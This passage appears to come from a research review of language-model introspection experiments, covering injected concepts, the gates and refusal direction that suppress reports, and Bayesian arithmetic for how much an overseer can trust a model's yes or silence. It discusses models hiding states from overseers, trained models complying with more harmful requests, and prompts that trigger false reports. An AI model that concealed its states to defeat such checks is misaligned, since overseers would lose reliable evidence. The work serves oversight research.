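Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models that discovered how recent their training data was and concluded that they must be a newer model. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come more from what they read in training about earlier systems than from their own behaviour. If so, a model that says it cannot carry out a cyberattack may be describing its predecessors, and an overseer would need to test the ability directly.

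## Why models stay silent and what makes them report more

Confidence ratings and comparisons can reveal evidence that a model's yes-or-no answers hide, but they don't explain why the model says no. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues studied Gemma-3-27B's internals and found that the model says no by default, and says yes only if an injection disturbs its activations enough to switch that default off.

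### How an injection turns a no into a yes

In each layer of the model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a network called an MLP processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues studied the MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of an MLP that break its activity into many features. A feature is a pattern that becomes active on a recognisable kind of text, such as text about geology.

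Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and the researchers injected concepts at layer 37. On their account, the answer then takes shape in four steps:

1. The injected vector activates features in the next few layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Some respond to a particular concept, such as "granite", and others to many concepts. They become more active as the injection gets stronger.
2. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of other features, called gates, in layers 45 to 61.
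3. The gates push the answer towards "no", and they are most active when there is no injection.
4. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model says yes. Otherwise it gives its default answer.

In ordinary text, the most influential gate activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". It therefore seems to be part of how the model produces "no" in general, not only in response to questions about injected thoughts.

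To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the 200 strongest gates to the levels they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' levels from injection trials into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect something in up to 25.1% of them. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no clear difference.

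The evidence is spread much more widely than the gates. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 evidence carriers to cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

The gates also affect detection more than identification. When the researchers made the model begin its answer by claiming to detect a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. A model can therefore deny an injection while still having usable information about the concept.

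The model stays silent when the evidence carriers don't suppress the gates enough. The model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. Evidence carriers lowered the main gate's activity for both, but they lowered it less for concepts the model rarely detected. The main gate's activity correlated only weakly with detection (−0.23), so that gate alone accounts for about 5% of the variation.

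### Evidence against a single "yes" direction

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. Macar and colleagues took the direction from the average undetected concept vector to the average detected one, and swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. If this component determined detection, the swap should have reversed which concepts the model detected.

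| | Original vectors | This component swapped | Everything else swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts the model usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Concepts it usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The rest of the vector matters about as much as the direction. In another test, the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected both the result and its opposite. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% for pairs it detected poorly. A detector that relied on a single direction could respond to at most one of the two versions.

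*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar arrangement in three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models had to identify which of ten marked tokens contained an injection, or answer "none". The study traced their answers to attention heads, which pass information between tokens. In each model, a group of 32 heads influenced whether it reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the first group made the model answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the location.

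Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered and traced the main effect to MLPs, so the two studies disagree about which components are responsible. Both may be right, since they used different models and tasks, and the other study searched for heads that work as a group. Its method also avoids a weakness of transcoders, which may not reproduce the model's computation exactly.

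The second study also shows that the default can depend on the answer format. With no injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 96.7% of trials when the positions were labeled A to J in order, but in only 13.3% when they were labeled with the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order.

### Where the default comes from

The base version of Gemma-3-27B has no such default. It claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Its gates also responded much more weakly to injections. Post-training therefore seems to create both the low false-positive rate and the mechanism behind many of the misses.

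To find out which part of post-training is responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. The first stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The next is direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model is given two answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. False positives remained common after supervised fine-tuning and fell to nearly zero after DPO.

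The researchers then took the version that had received only supervised fine-tuning and trained copies of it in different ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers:

| Further training | Sensitivity minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 points |
| Preference training | +14.4 points |
| Preference training, better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 points |
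| Preference training, better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

A negative score means that the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there was one. Preference training helped because it compared good answers with worse ones; training the model only to imitate the same good answers did not help.

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on mathematics, code or multilingual text alone gave a positive score, and so did training with any one subject left out. Models can therefore learn to tell injection trials from control trials as a by-product of training on ordinary tasks, though Macar and colleagues did not find out how. The Gemma base model scored only +4.6 after their own preference training, compared with +38.2 for Google's released version, so other parts of Google's training must contribute.

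Even the released model sometimes departs from its default and reports an injected thought when there is none. Each question in these experiments begins with a trial number, and the researchers found no false positives with the numbers 1 to 10. But "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples. The model also made false reports when the prompt asked it to write a scene in which an AI describes its internal state.

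### Removing the habit of denial

Post-training also teaches many models to deny that they have thoughts or feelings, which Shiller considers a confounding factor in these experiments. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit is related to refusing harmful requests. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, which an experimenter can find by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Subtracting that direction while the model runs makes it refuse much less.

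Subtracting it from Gemma-3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. These figures are for an injection strength of 2, because the altered model became less coherent at higher strengths. The model named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%. As a share of detections, this was a drop from about 43% to 38%, so the additional reports were nearly as informative as the original ones.

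The d′ formula helps to show whether the model became better at telling the trials apart or just more willing to say yes. The original model's true false-positive rate is unknown, so the table tries two plausible values:

| | Before, if the true rate is 0.5% | Before, if the true rate is 0.1% | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 10.8% | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
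| d′ | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The threshold fell far in either case, while d′ rose by about 0.5 or hardly changed. If the threshold alone had moved, sensitivity would have been between 45% and 66% at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. Most, and possibly all, of the improvement therefore came from a greater willingness to report. This calculation again assumes two bell curves of equal width.

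The gates still worked in the altered model, so the refusal direction and the gates appear to be separate obstacles to answering yes. In a simpler version of the experiment on five models, each model's largest improvement in sensitivity minus false-positive rate ranged from 14.6 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to 58.2 for Gemma-3-27B. Subtracting a random direction of the same size generally did not help.

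An overseer could hardly use this method on a deployed model, since it also removes the model's resistance to harmful requests. Macar and colleagues therefore tried a narrower change, using preference training on the same five models with about 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer affirmed having something that works like an internal state, and the other denied it. At an injection strength of 2, this training raised all five models' scores and kept false positives near zero.

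Training on pairs that rewarded an emotional style produced many false positives, and training on pairs that rewarded tentative wording had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing the denial rather than from changing the tone. But the training also teaches a model to make claims about its inner life that nobody can check.

A model's stock denial that it has feelings can't explain every silence. Ferrara added a released set of trained weights to Qwen2.5-7B that removes this denial, then injected the pain vector. The model chose "a non-emotional push" more often in every condition, including trials with no injection, but it still did not name the pain.

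### Evidence that fades before the output

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tracked the answer of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, through its 64 layers. They injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 and switched the injection off before asking the model about it. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

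Signs of the injection appeared at about layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept the researchers had injected peaked at layers 61 and 62 and also faded before the output. With the plain prompt, the final probability of "yes" was only 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one, so someone who read only the model's answers would have seen almost no sign of the injection.

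The researchers offer three possible reasons for the late drop, none of which they tested:

- Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities.
- The text that models learn from may contain few examples of an AI that can introspect.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious no.

The Gemma results support the post-training explanation, but nobody has checked whether the same kind of gates cause the drop in Qwen.

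### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to increase reporting. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the experiment with six background conditions to make 24 prompts. One background text explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Paired with an accurate description of the injection, this text raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and added few false positives.

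Some other results are harder to explain. A vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" reached 68% accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) without any background text, compared with 50% for the accurate description alone. It did best of all, at 84%, when the researchers added a passage of meaningless mock Latin. Telling the model, wrongly, that they had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the model evidently could not tell what kind of change they had made.

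Part of the increase may also come from uncertainty. Under the accurate description, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on misleading questions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" (they don't), compared with up to 39.1 points on the question about injections. Injections hardly affected questions with well-known answers, and random vectors had little effect on the question about injections.

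The same background text had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Its false positive rate rose to 97%, a specificity of 3%. Since accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity must have been about 73%. With this prompt, the model was therefore less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was none. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 55% to 88.6%, but other background texts also raised it to between 79% and 94%, so the improvement did not depend on explaining introspection.

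A prompt that works on one model may not work on the next, even if the new model is larger. A prompt that works for everyday concepts may also fail for the states an overseer cares about. In a preliminary test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector that captured the difference between the Qwen model and a version that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. They do not count the result as detection. Across the prompts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 2.0 percentage points on questions about an injection, compared with 16.6 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

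### Training models to report injections

Training on examples of injections produces the largest gains. Macar and colleagues left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained only a single vector, which they added to the activations at layer 29 on every run. The training examples covered 400 concepts and taught the model to name the injected concept, or to say no when there was no injection. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly identifying the concept by 54.7 points, with no observed false positives.

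Part of the vector pushes the model towards answering "yes" in general, which probably helps offset the gates. That push alone would also have produced false positives, so the model must still have been responding to the injections.

The trained vector greatly improved one kind of self-report but made two other kinds of openness worse. Macar and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with hints and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. On one set of questions, it did so 37.5% of the time without the vector and 21.5% with it. On a harder set, the rate fell from 44.6% to 19.4%. The model also became worse at noticing that someone else had written a reply attributed to it, with the rate falling from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its answers in these tests were about half as long with the vector.

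Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, went further and trained seven models with small sets of added weights called adapters. They used 500 concepts and included trials with no injection and trials with random vectors, so that the models would learn when to say no. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct identification after training |
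|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test. Each evaluation had only 125 control trials, so the true rate could still be as high as 2.4% (at 95% confidence). Gemma reported an injected concept for 6% of random vectors. When Rivera and Africa trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection on every trial.

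The training damaged other abilities, most severely in Gemma. By applying only a fraction of the adapter, the researchers could trade some detection for general ability:

| Fraction of Gemma's adapter applied | Detection | General knowledge test (MMLU) | School mathematics test (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
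| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

The Qwen models lost less on these tests, but Qwen2.5-32B became less safe. It complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before training and 23% afterwards, even with nothing injected. Rivera and Africa had filled half of the training data with ordinary instructions to prevent this kind of damage.

Learning to report injections also didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, Qwen2.5-32B gave that answer 34.8% of the time after training, compared with 21.2% before. This is partly because strong injections often made the untrained model produce nonsense, while the trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that reports interference can also resist it.

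Training does not have to reduce general knowledge this much. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 9.6% to 60.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Its score on the same general knowledge test fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. But the 8-billion-parameter model improved much less, from 16.8% to 28.3%.

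### Whether training reveals an ability or installs one

Singh and colleagues warn in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The difference matters to an overseer because training that removes an obstacle to an existing general ability might also improve reports about states outside the training data. A newly installed detector would probably work only for states like those it was trained on.

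Some of the evidence suggests that the models could already detect injections. The background text and the removal of the refusal direction each made some models report far more injections, though neither gave the models any practice at detecting them. The vector that Macar and colleagues trained has only 5,376 numbers, in a model with 27 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to have added a complex new mechanism.

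Rivera and Africa conclude that training Gemma 2 9B redirects a process the model already had. As an injected vector passes through the later layers, the trained model gradually turns it towards one direction that leads to a report. The untrained model transforms injected vectors almost as regularly, but the result points in a different direction. When the researchers put the untrained model's result into the trained model, it did not trigger a report.

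It seems most likely, then, that these models already carry evidence of an injection and that training connects that evidence to the answer. The connection can work for only a narrow range of vectors. Rivera and Africa used ten methods to calculate vectors for the same kinds of concepts. Gemma detected at least 64% of the vectors that were close in direction to the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those that pointed elsewhere.

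Hahami and colleagues report that their training carried over to a task the models had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger, but for the smallest model it did not carry over reliably. That model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, when guessing would give 50%, though it reached 100% at the best settings.

The same doubt applies to models trained to admit misconduct. An overseer can test this by leaving whole kinds of state out of the training and checking whether the model reports them. When Ferrara did this with injected emotions and topics, the trained models reported many of the omitted states as "nothing" and mostly labeled the others as a similar state from their training.

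## What a positive report and a silence are each worth

An overseer has to infer from a model's answer how likely the model is to be in the reported state, as a doctor infers a patient's condition from a test result. Baeyens and colleagues object to using sensitivity and specificity in diagnosis because both rates give the probability of a result when the condition is already known. Bayes' rule combines them with the base rate to give the probability an overseer needs.

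### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose an overseer asks the same question in N sessions, and the state is present in a proportion p of them. The model correctly reports the state in N × p × sensitivity sessions and wrongly reports it in N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) sessions. Dividing the true yeses by the false ones gives the odds that a yes is true. N cancels out, which leaves:

odds after a yes = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

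Here p / (1 − p) is the odds before anyone asked. A base rate of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99. Counting the silences in the same way gives:

odds after a silence = p / (1 − p) × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Both formulas multiply the earlier odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is when the state is present than when it is absent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and so has no diagnostic value (*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*). The ratio for a yes can rise to infinity, which would confirm the state, and the ratio for a silence can fall to 0, which would rule it out.

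Neither ratio includes the base rate. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* describes this as their main advantage, because it lets doctors compare tests across different populations. An overseer can therefore measure the ratios on a test set where half the cases have the state and apply them to sessions where it is rare, provided the cases are otherwise alike.

### A yes about a rare state

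With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 3%, the likelihood ratio for a yes is 20 / 3, or about 6.7. Suppose the state is present in 1% of 100,000 sessions. The model reports it in 200 of the 1,000 sessions where it is present and in 2,970 of the 99,000 where it is absent. Only 200 of the 3,170 yeses, or 6.3%, are true.

This table gives the probability that a yes is true at other base rates, and for a model with a much lower false-positive rate:

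| Base rate | False-positive rate 3% (ratio 6.7) | False-positive rate 0.1% (ratio 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 43% | 96% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with the false-alarm rate in either column. In an experiment that injects a concept on half the trials, a yes is probably true at either rate. If a state occurs in one session in a hundred, a yes is probably true at the lower rate but probably false at the higher one. If it occurs in one session in a thousand, most yeses are false at both rates. A clean record in 100 trials therefore doesn't make a model's report of a rare state trustworthy.

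A yes is more likely to be true than false only if the false-positive rate is lower than the sensitivity multiplied by p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. With 20% sensitivity, the limit is about 0.2% when the base rate is 1%, and 0.02% when it is 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below these limits, an experimenter would need about 1,500 and 15,000 control trials, respectively, with no false alarms.

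Low sensitivity also makes a yes weaker evidence, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* points out for medical tests. If the model above caught 95% of cases instead of 20%, with the same 3% false-alarm rate, its likelihood ratio would be 32. A yes about a state with a 1% base rate would then be true 24% of the time instead of 6.3%.

Ordinary use can limit the estimate of a model's false-positive rate more tightly than most experiments can. If a model reports the state in 50 of 100,000 sessions, and nearly all sessions lack the state, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every report is false. But the count doesn't show how many of the 50 reports are true. If the state occurs in one session in 1,000, a model with 20% sensitivity will correctly report about 20 of the 100 cases, so about 40% of its reports are true. If the state occurs in one session in 10,000,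 the model will correctly report about two of the 10 cases, so about 4% of its reports are true. The overseer has to investigate some of the reports to find out which percentage is closer.

### The same arithmetic for the polygraph

Security agencies face this problem when they use the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supports and set the threshold for failing in two ways:

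| Threshold for failing | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies among those who fail | Spies among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| High | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

The d′ is about 1.8 in both rows, which happens to match the worked example based on Opus 4.1, and the high threshold has the same 20% sensitivity as that example. Failing the test at that threshold raises the probability that an employee is a spy about fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 4.9%, but 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal.

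The high threshold classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for a rare condition, because the right answer is no in nearly every case.

The National Research Council concluded that if agencies use the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors who screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test can usually follow up a positive result with a more accurate test, whereas polygraph examiners cannot. An overseer of a language model may have a more accurate way to check the model's claims about conduct that left a record, but often has none for its claims about internal states.

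### Which part of a yes the evidence supports

A likelihood ratio applies only to the kind of claim the experiment counted. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought, named constellations, and added that Orion and the Big Dipper were appearing "vividly" in its processing. The likelihood ratio for a yes supports the claim that something is unusual, but not the name or the description.

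When a model reports detecting a concept, how much to trust the name it gives depends on the model and the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma-3-27B named the concept correctly in 66% of detections for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time, but in only 47% for concepts it seldom detected.

The value of a positive report also depends on which concept the model names. About three-quarters of the wrong names from Qwen3-235B were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald simply asked the same model to name a word, it gave "apple" a 97% probability. Suppose a model with this habit names a concept in 100 detections and is right in 25 of them, with injections drawn evenly from several hundred concepts. It will wrongly answer "apple" about 56 times. Of the other 44 answers, 25 will be right, or 57%. An answer of "apple" is therefore almost no evidence that "apple"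 was the injected concept, while any other name is more likely right than wrong.

When the model names a concept may also help indicate whether the name is correct. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses came earlier in the response than correct ones, perhaps because the injected vector takes some time to overcome the model's default answer.

A positive report may also include a claim about where a thought came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* asked Gemma-3-27B to report both what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought. In 22.7% of trials with a plain grey image and an injected concept, the model listed the concept as something it saw. With a paraphrased prompt and nothing injected, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, typically naming an association with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

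Even if the model detected every injection under the paraphrased prompt, the ratio for a yes with such pictures would be 1 / 0.93, or about 1.1. Under the original prompt, the same model detected 44.7% of injections made with a grey image and rarely raised a false alarm, which gives a ratio of about 145.

### What a silence is worth

If a model has 20% sensitivity and gives no false positives, the likelihood ratio for a silence is 0.8. A silence then lowers the probability of the state from 50% to 44%, from 10% to 8.2%, or from 1% to 0.8%. The false-positive rate hardly matters, since a rate of 3% would raise the ratio only to 0.82.

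A silence can still look reliable when the state is rare, even though it tells us little. At a base rate of 1%, the state is absent in 99.2% of the sessions where the model reports nothing, compared with 99% of all sessions, so the silence adds only 0.2 percentage points. Baeyens and colleagues make the same point about medicine: an acceptable share of a low-sensitivity test's negative results can be correct merely because the disease is rare.

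A silence lowers the probability of the state only a little because the model is silent in nearly every session. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions contain the state, and the model reports it in two of them, with no false alarms. Each report raises the probability by 90 percentage points, from 10% to 100%. Each of the 98 silences lowers it by about 1.8 points. The total rise and total fall are both 180 points. They must be equal because asking the question doesn't change how many sessions contain the state.

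The ratios vary between experiments, and with the circumstances in which a model answers:

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ratio for a yes | Ratio for a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, "Do you detect an injected thought?" | 20% | 0% (at most 3%) | at least 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B, plain grey image | 44.7% | 0.3% | 145 | 0.55 |
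| Gemma-3-27B, image of an unrelated object | 15.3% | 0.3% | 50 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 32B, prompt with information about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 | 0.61 |
| Anti-Sm antibody test for lupus | 16.9% | 0.3% | 65 | 0.83 |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 20% | 0.4% | 51 | 0.8 |

The Qwen figures come from *Latent Introspection*, and both Gemma rows use the same overall false-positive rate. Silence from Opus 4.1 is slightly stronger evidence that nothing was injected after the vaguer question than after the original one, because the model said yes to more of the injections when asked the vaguer question.

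Gemma's silence is much weaker evidence that nothing was injected when the image contains an object. The same injections produced about a third as many reports when the image showed something unrelated, and tests with real photographs showed a similar drop. Most ordinary sessions also give a model plenty of other material to process, so a ratio measured with an almost empty prompt may overstate how strong that evidence is in those sessions.

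The order of the questions can make a silence worth nothing. When *Did I See It or Think It?* asked Gemma about the injection before asking what it saw, the model reported no injections, so its silence had a ratio of 1. The model still had usable evidence of the injected concept. Adding a vector that pushed it towards reporting made it report 80% of injections, and in 38.7% of trials it both named the concept correctly and kept the concept separate from the image.

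### Different kinds of silence

The replies counted as silences so far are not equally reassuring. Some are garbled, and some denials show traces of the injected concept, like the one that mentioned a calm ocean.

Each kind of reply has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose an imaginary model gives these replies in 100 trials of each type:

| Reply | State present | State absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
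| Yes | 20 | 0 | very high |
| Garbled or off-topic | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Clear no | 65 | 99 | 0.66 |

If the overseer counted garbled replies as silences, the ratio for a silence would be 0.8. Counting them separately makes them fairly strong evidence that something is wrong and makes a clear no a little more reassuring. This only works if garbled replies are rare when the state is absent, which the overseer would have to check on ordinary sessions. Oddly worded denials could form another category.

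### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

If a yes is evidence that the state is present, a no is always some evidence that it is absent, so the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally. When a model says yes more often with the state present than with it absent, a no must be less common with the state present, which puts the ratio for a no below 1.

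The saying is still useful when the evidence was unlikely to be found anyway. Biologists believed the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the age of the dinosaurs because they had found no later fossils of it. In 1938 a living one turned up off South Africa. Few animals leave fossils that anyone finds, so the missing fossils were weak evidence of extinction.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this way of thinking the Probabilistic View, on which absence of evidence is evidence of absence when we would strongly expect to find evidence if the hypothesis were true. For self-reports, sensitivity measures how strongly we should expect a report. We have little reason to expect one from an untrained model that reports one injection in five. The Qwen2.5-32B model that Rivera and Africa trained to notice injections reported 95.5% of them, so its silence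 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and would lower a 10% probability of an injection to about 0.5%. Its silence is therefore good evidence of absence for injections like those it was trained on.

Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View leaves out part of scientific practice. Geologists disagree about when the Earth's plates began to move. Blueschist, which many of them think forms only where one plate slides beneath another, is missing from rocks older than about a billion years. Evidence that old often doesn't survive, so on the Probabilistic View the missing blueschist should count for little. Brewer argues that geologists are still right to treat it as evidence that plates weren't sliding beneath one another then, because doing so gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions, such as whether erosion would have destroyed the rock. Brewer calls this the Pragmatic View.

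An overseer could use a silence in the same way, by provisionally assuming that the state is absent and asking what else would have to be true. The model would have to contain information about the state, that information would have to be able to reach its answer, and the model would have to be disposed to report it. Researchers can test each assumption.

But the Pragmatic View offers a reason to investigate, not a reason to think the state less probable. A geologist who provisionally accepts the wrong date loses little if the research continues. An overseer who accepts a silence usually does so to stop checking and let the model keep working. The benefit Brewer describes then disappears, and the overseer has only the likelihood ratio to rely on.

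### Asking again

Since one silence is weak evidence, an overseer might repeat the question. If each silence multiplied the odds by 0.8, ten silences would multiply them by 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and a probability of 10% would fall to 1.2%.

This calculation assumes that the answers are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the state is present, one answer tells us nothing about the next. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that under this assumption, repeating even a very lopsided test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis. In its example, a negative result is informative and a positive one is nearly worthless, which is the reverse of the usual self-report.

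Suppose instead that the model can never report half of all states and reports each of the others 40% of the time. Its sensitivity is still 20%, and a single silence still has a ratio of 0.8. But further silences soon stop adding anything:

| Silences in a row | Ratio if answers are independent | Ratio if half of states are never reportable | Chance that the next question catches the state, in the second case |
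|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

Ten silences lower an initial probability of 10% only to 5.3%, and no number of further questions can bring it below 5.26%. The early questions catch most of the states the model can report, so a state they miss is probably one it can't report. Similarly, in medical testing, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients the first missed. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* says such dependence is likely between tests that rely on the same biological phenomenon, and repeated questions to one model rely on the same network.

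The results for Gemma look much more like the second case. *Did I See It or Think It?* injected each of 150 concepts five times, and the model identified the concept in 32.1% of the samples. If the answers had been independent, it should have identified about 128 concepts at least once. It identified only 70, each in about 3.4 of the five samples on average. It failed all five times on the other 80, which is 53% of the concepts, compared with the 14% expected under independence. Some of these failures were trials where the model noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, so the figures for silence alone would be somewhat different.

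Repeating the test more times doesn't remove the problem. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma missed 63 of the 500 concepts every time, so even 100 silences about a concept drawn at random from that list would have a ratio of about 0.13. If the answers were independent, each with the model's average detection rate of 38%, the ratio would be practically zero.

Ignoring such differences between states always makes repeated silences look more informative than they are. An overseer who has cases where the truth is known can check for these differences by comparing the share of states the model misses every time with the share it would miss if its misses were independent, as in the calculation for the 150 concepts.

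### False alarms from repeated questions

Repeating a question also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 3% per question and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten questions is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. The model that can never report half of all states would answer yes at least once in about 50% of the sessions with the state. The ratio for at least one yes in ten questions is 50 / 26, or 1.9, much weaker than the 6.7 for a yes to a single question. An overseer who keeps asking until the model says yes, then treats that yes as if it were the first answer, will greatly overestimate its value as evidence.

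The remedy is to fix the number of questions in advance and require more than one yes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes ways to choose how many times to repeat a test and how many positive results to require. With the same imaginary model, requiring two yeses in ten questions would catch 48% of states and raise a false alarm in 3.5% of sessions without the state. The ratio of these two rates is about 14, so sensitivity and the value of a positive result are both higher than with one question.

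These gains depend on false alarms being independent from one question to the next. The "Trial 30" prompt that made Gemma report apples would presumably do so again if an overseer repeated it word for word. If false alarms come from something in the session that affects every answer, asking ten questions produces no more of them than asking one, but requiring a second yes doesn't remove any.

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives a formula for the number of independent positive results needed to reach a chosen level of certainty:

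number of yeses = ln(target odds / starting odds) / ln(likelihood ratio)

With a base rate of 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 6.7, it takes six yeses (5.2 rounded up) to be 95% certain that the state is present. With a ratio of 200, it takes two. But these counts apply only if every answer is a yes, and a model with 20% sensitivity would say yes six times in a row only about once in 16,000 tries, even when the state is present.

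If the answers are independent, a yes followed by a silence has a combined likelihood ratio of 6.7 × 0.82, or about 5.5. A later denial from a model that is usually silent is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an earlier yes.

Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result and recommends following a positive result with a different test. This advice applies even more to silences. A differently worded question may detect some states that the original misses, as the effect of question order on Gemma suggests, but each new wording needs its own control trials. A method that doesn't rely on the model's answers, such as a linear probe, is less likely to miss the same states as the questions do.

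### When a model has a reason to stay silent

All these calculations assume that the model reports whatever it can. A model that has learned to hide a state will be silent for another reason. Suppose it conceals the state in 90% of the cases where the state is present and otherwise behaves as before. Its sensitivity falls from 20% to 2%:

| | No concealment | Concealment in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
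| Sensitivity | 20% | 2% |
| Ratio for a silence, no false alarms | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Ratio for a yes, false-positive rate 0.1% | 200 | 20 |
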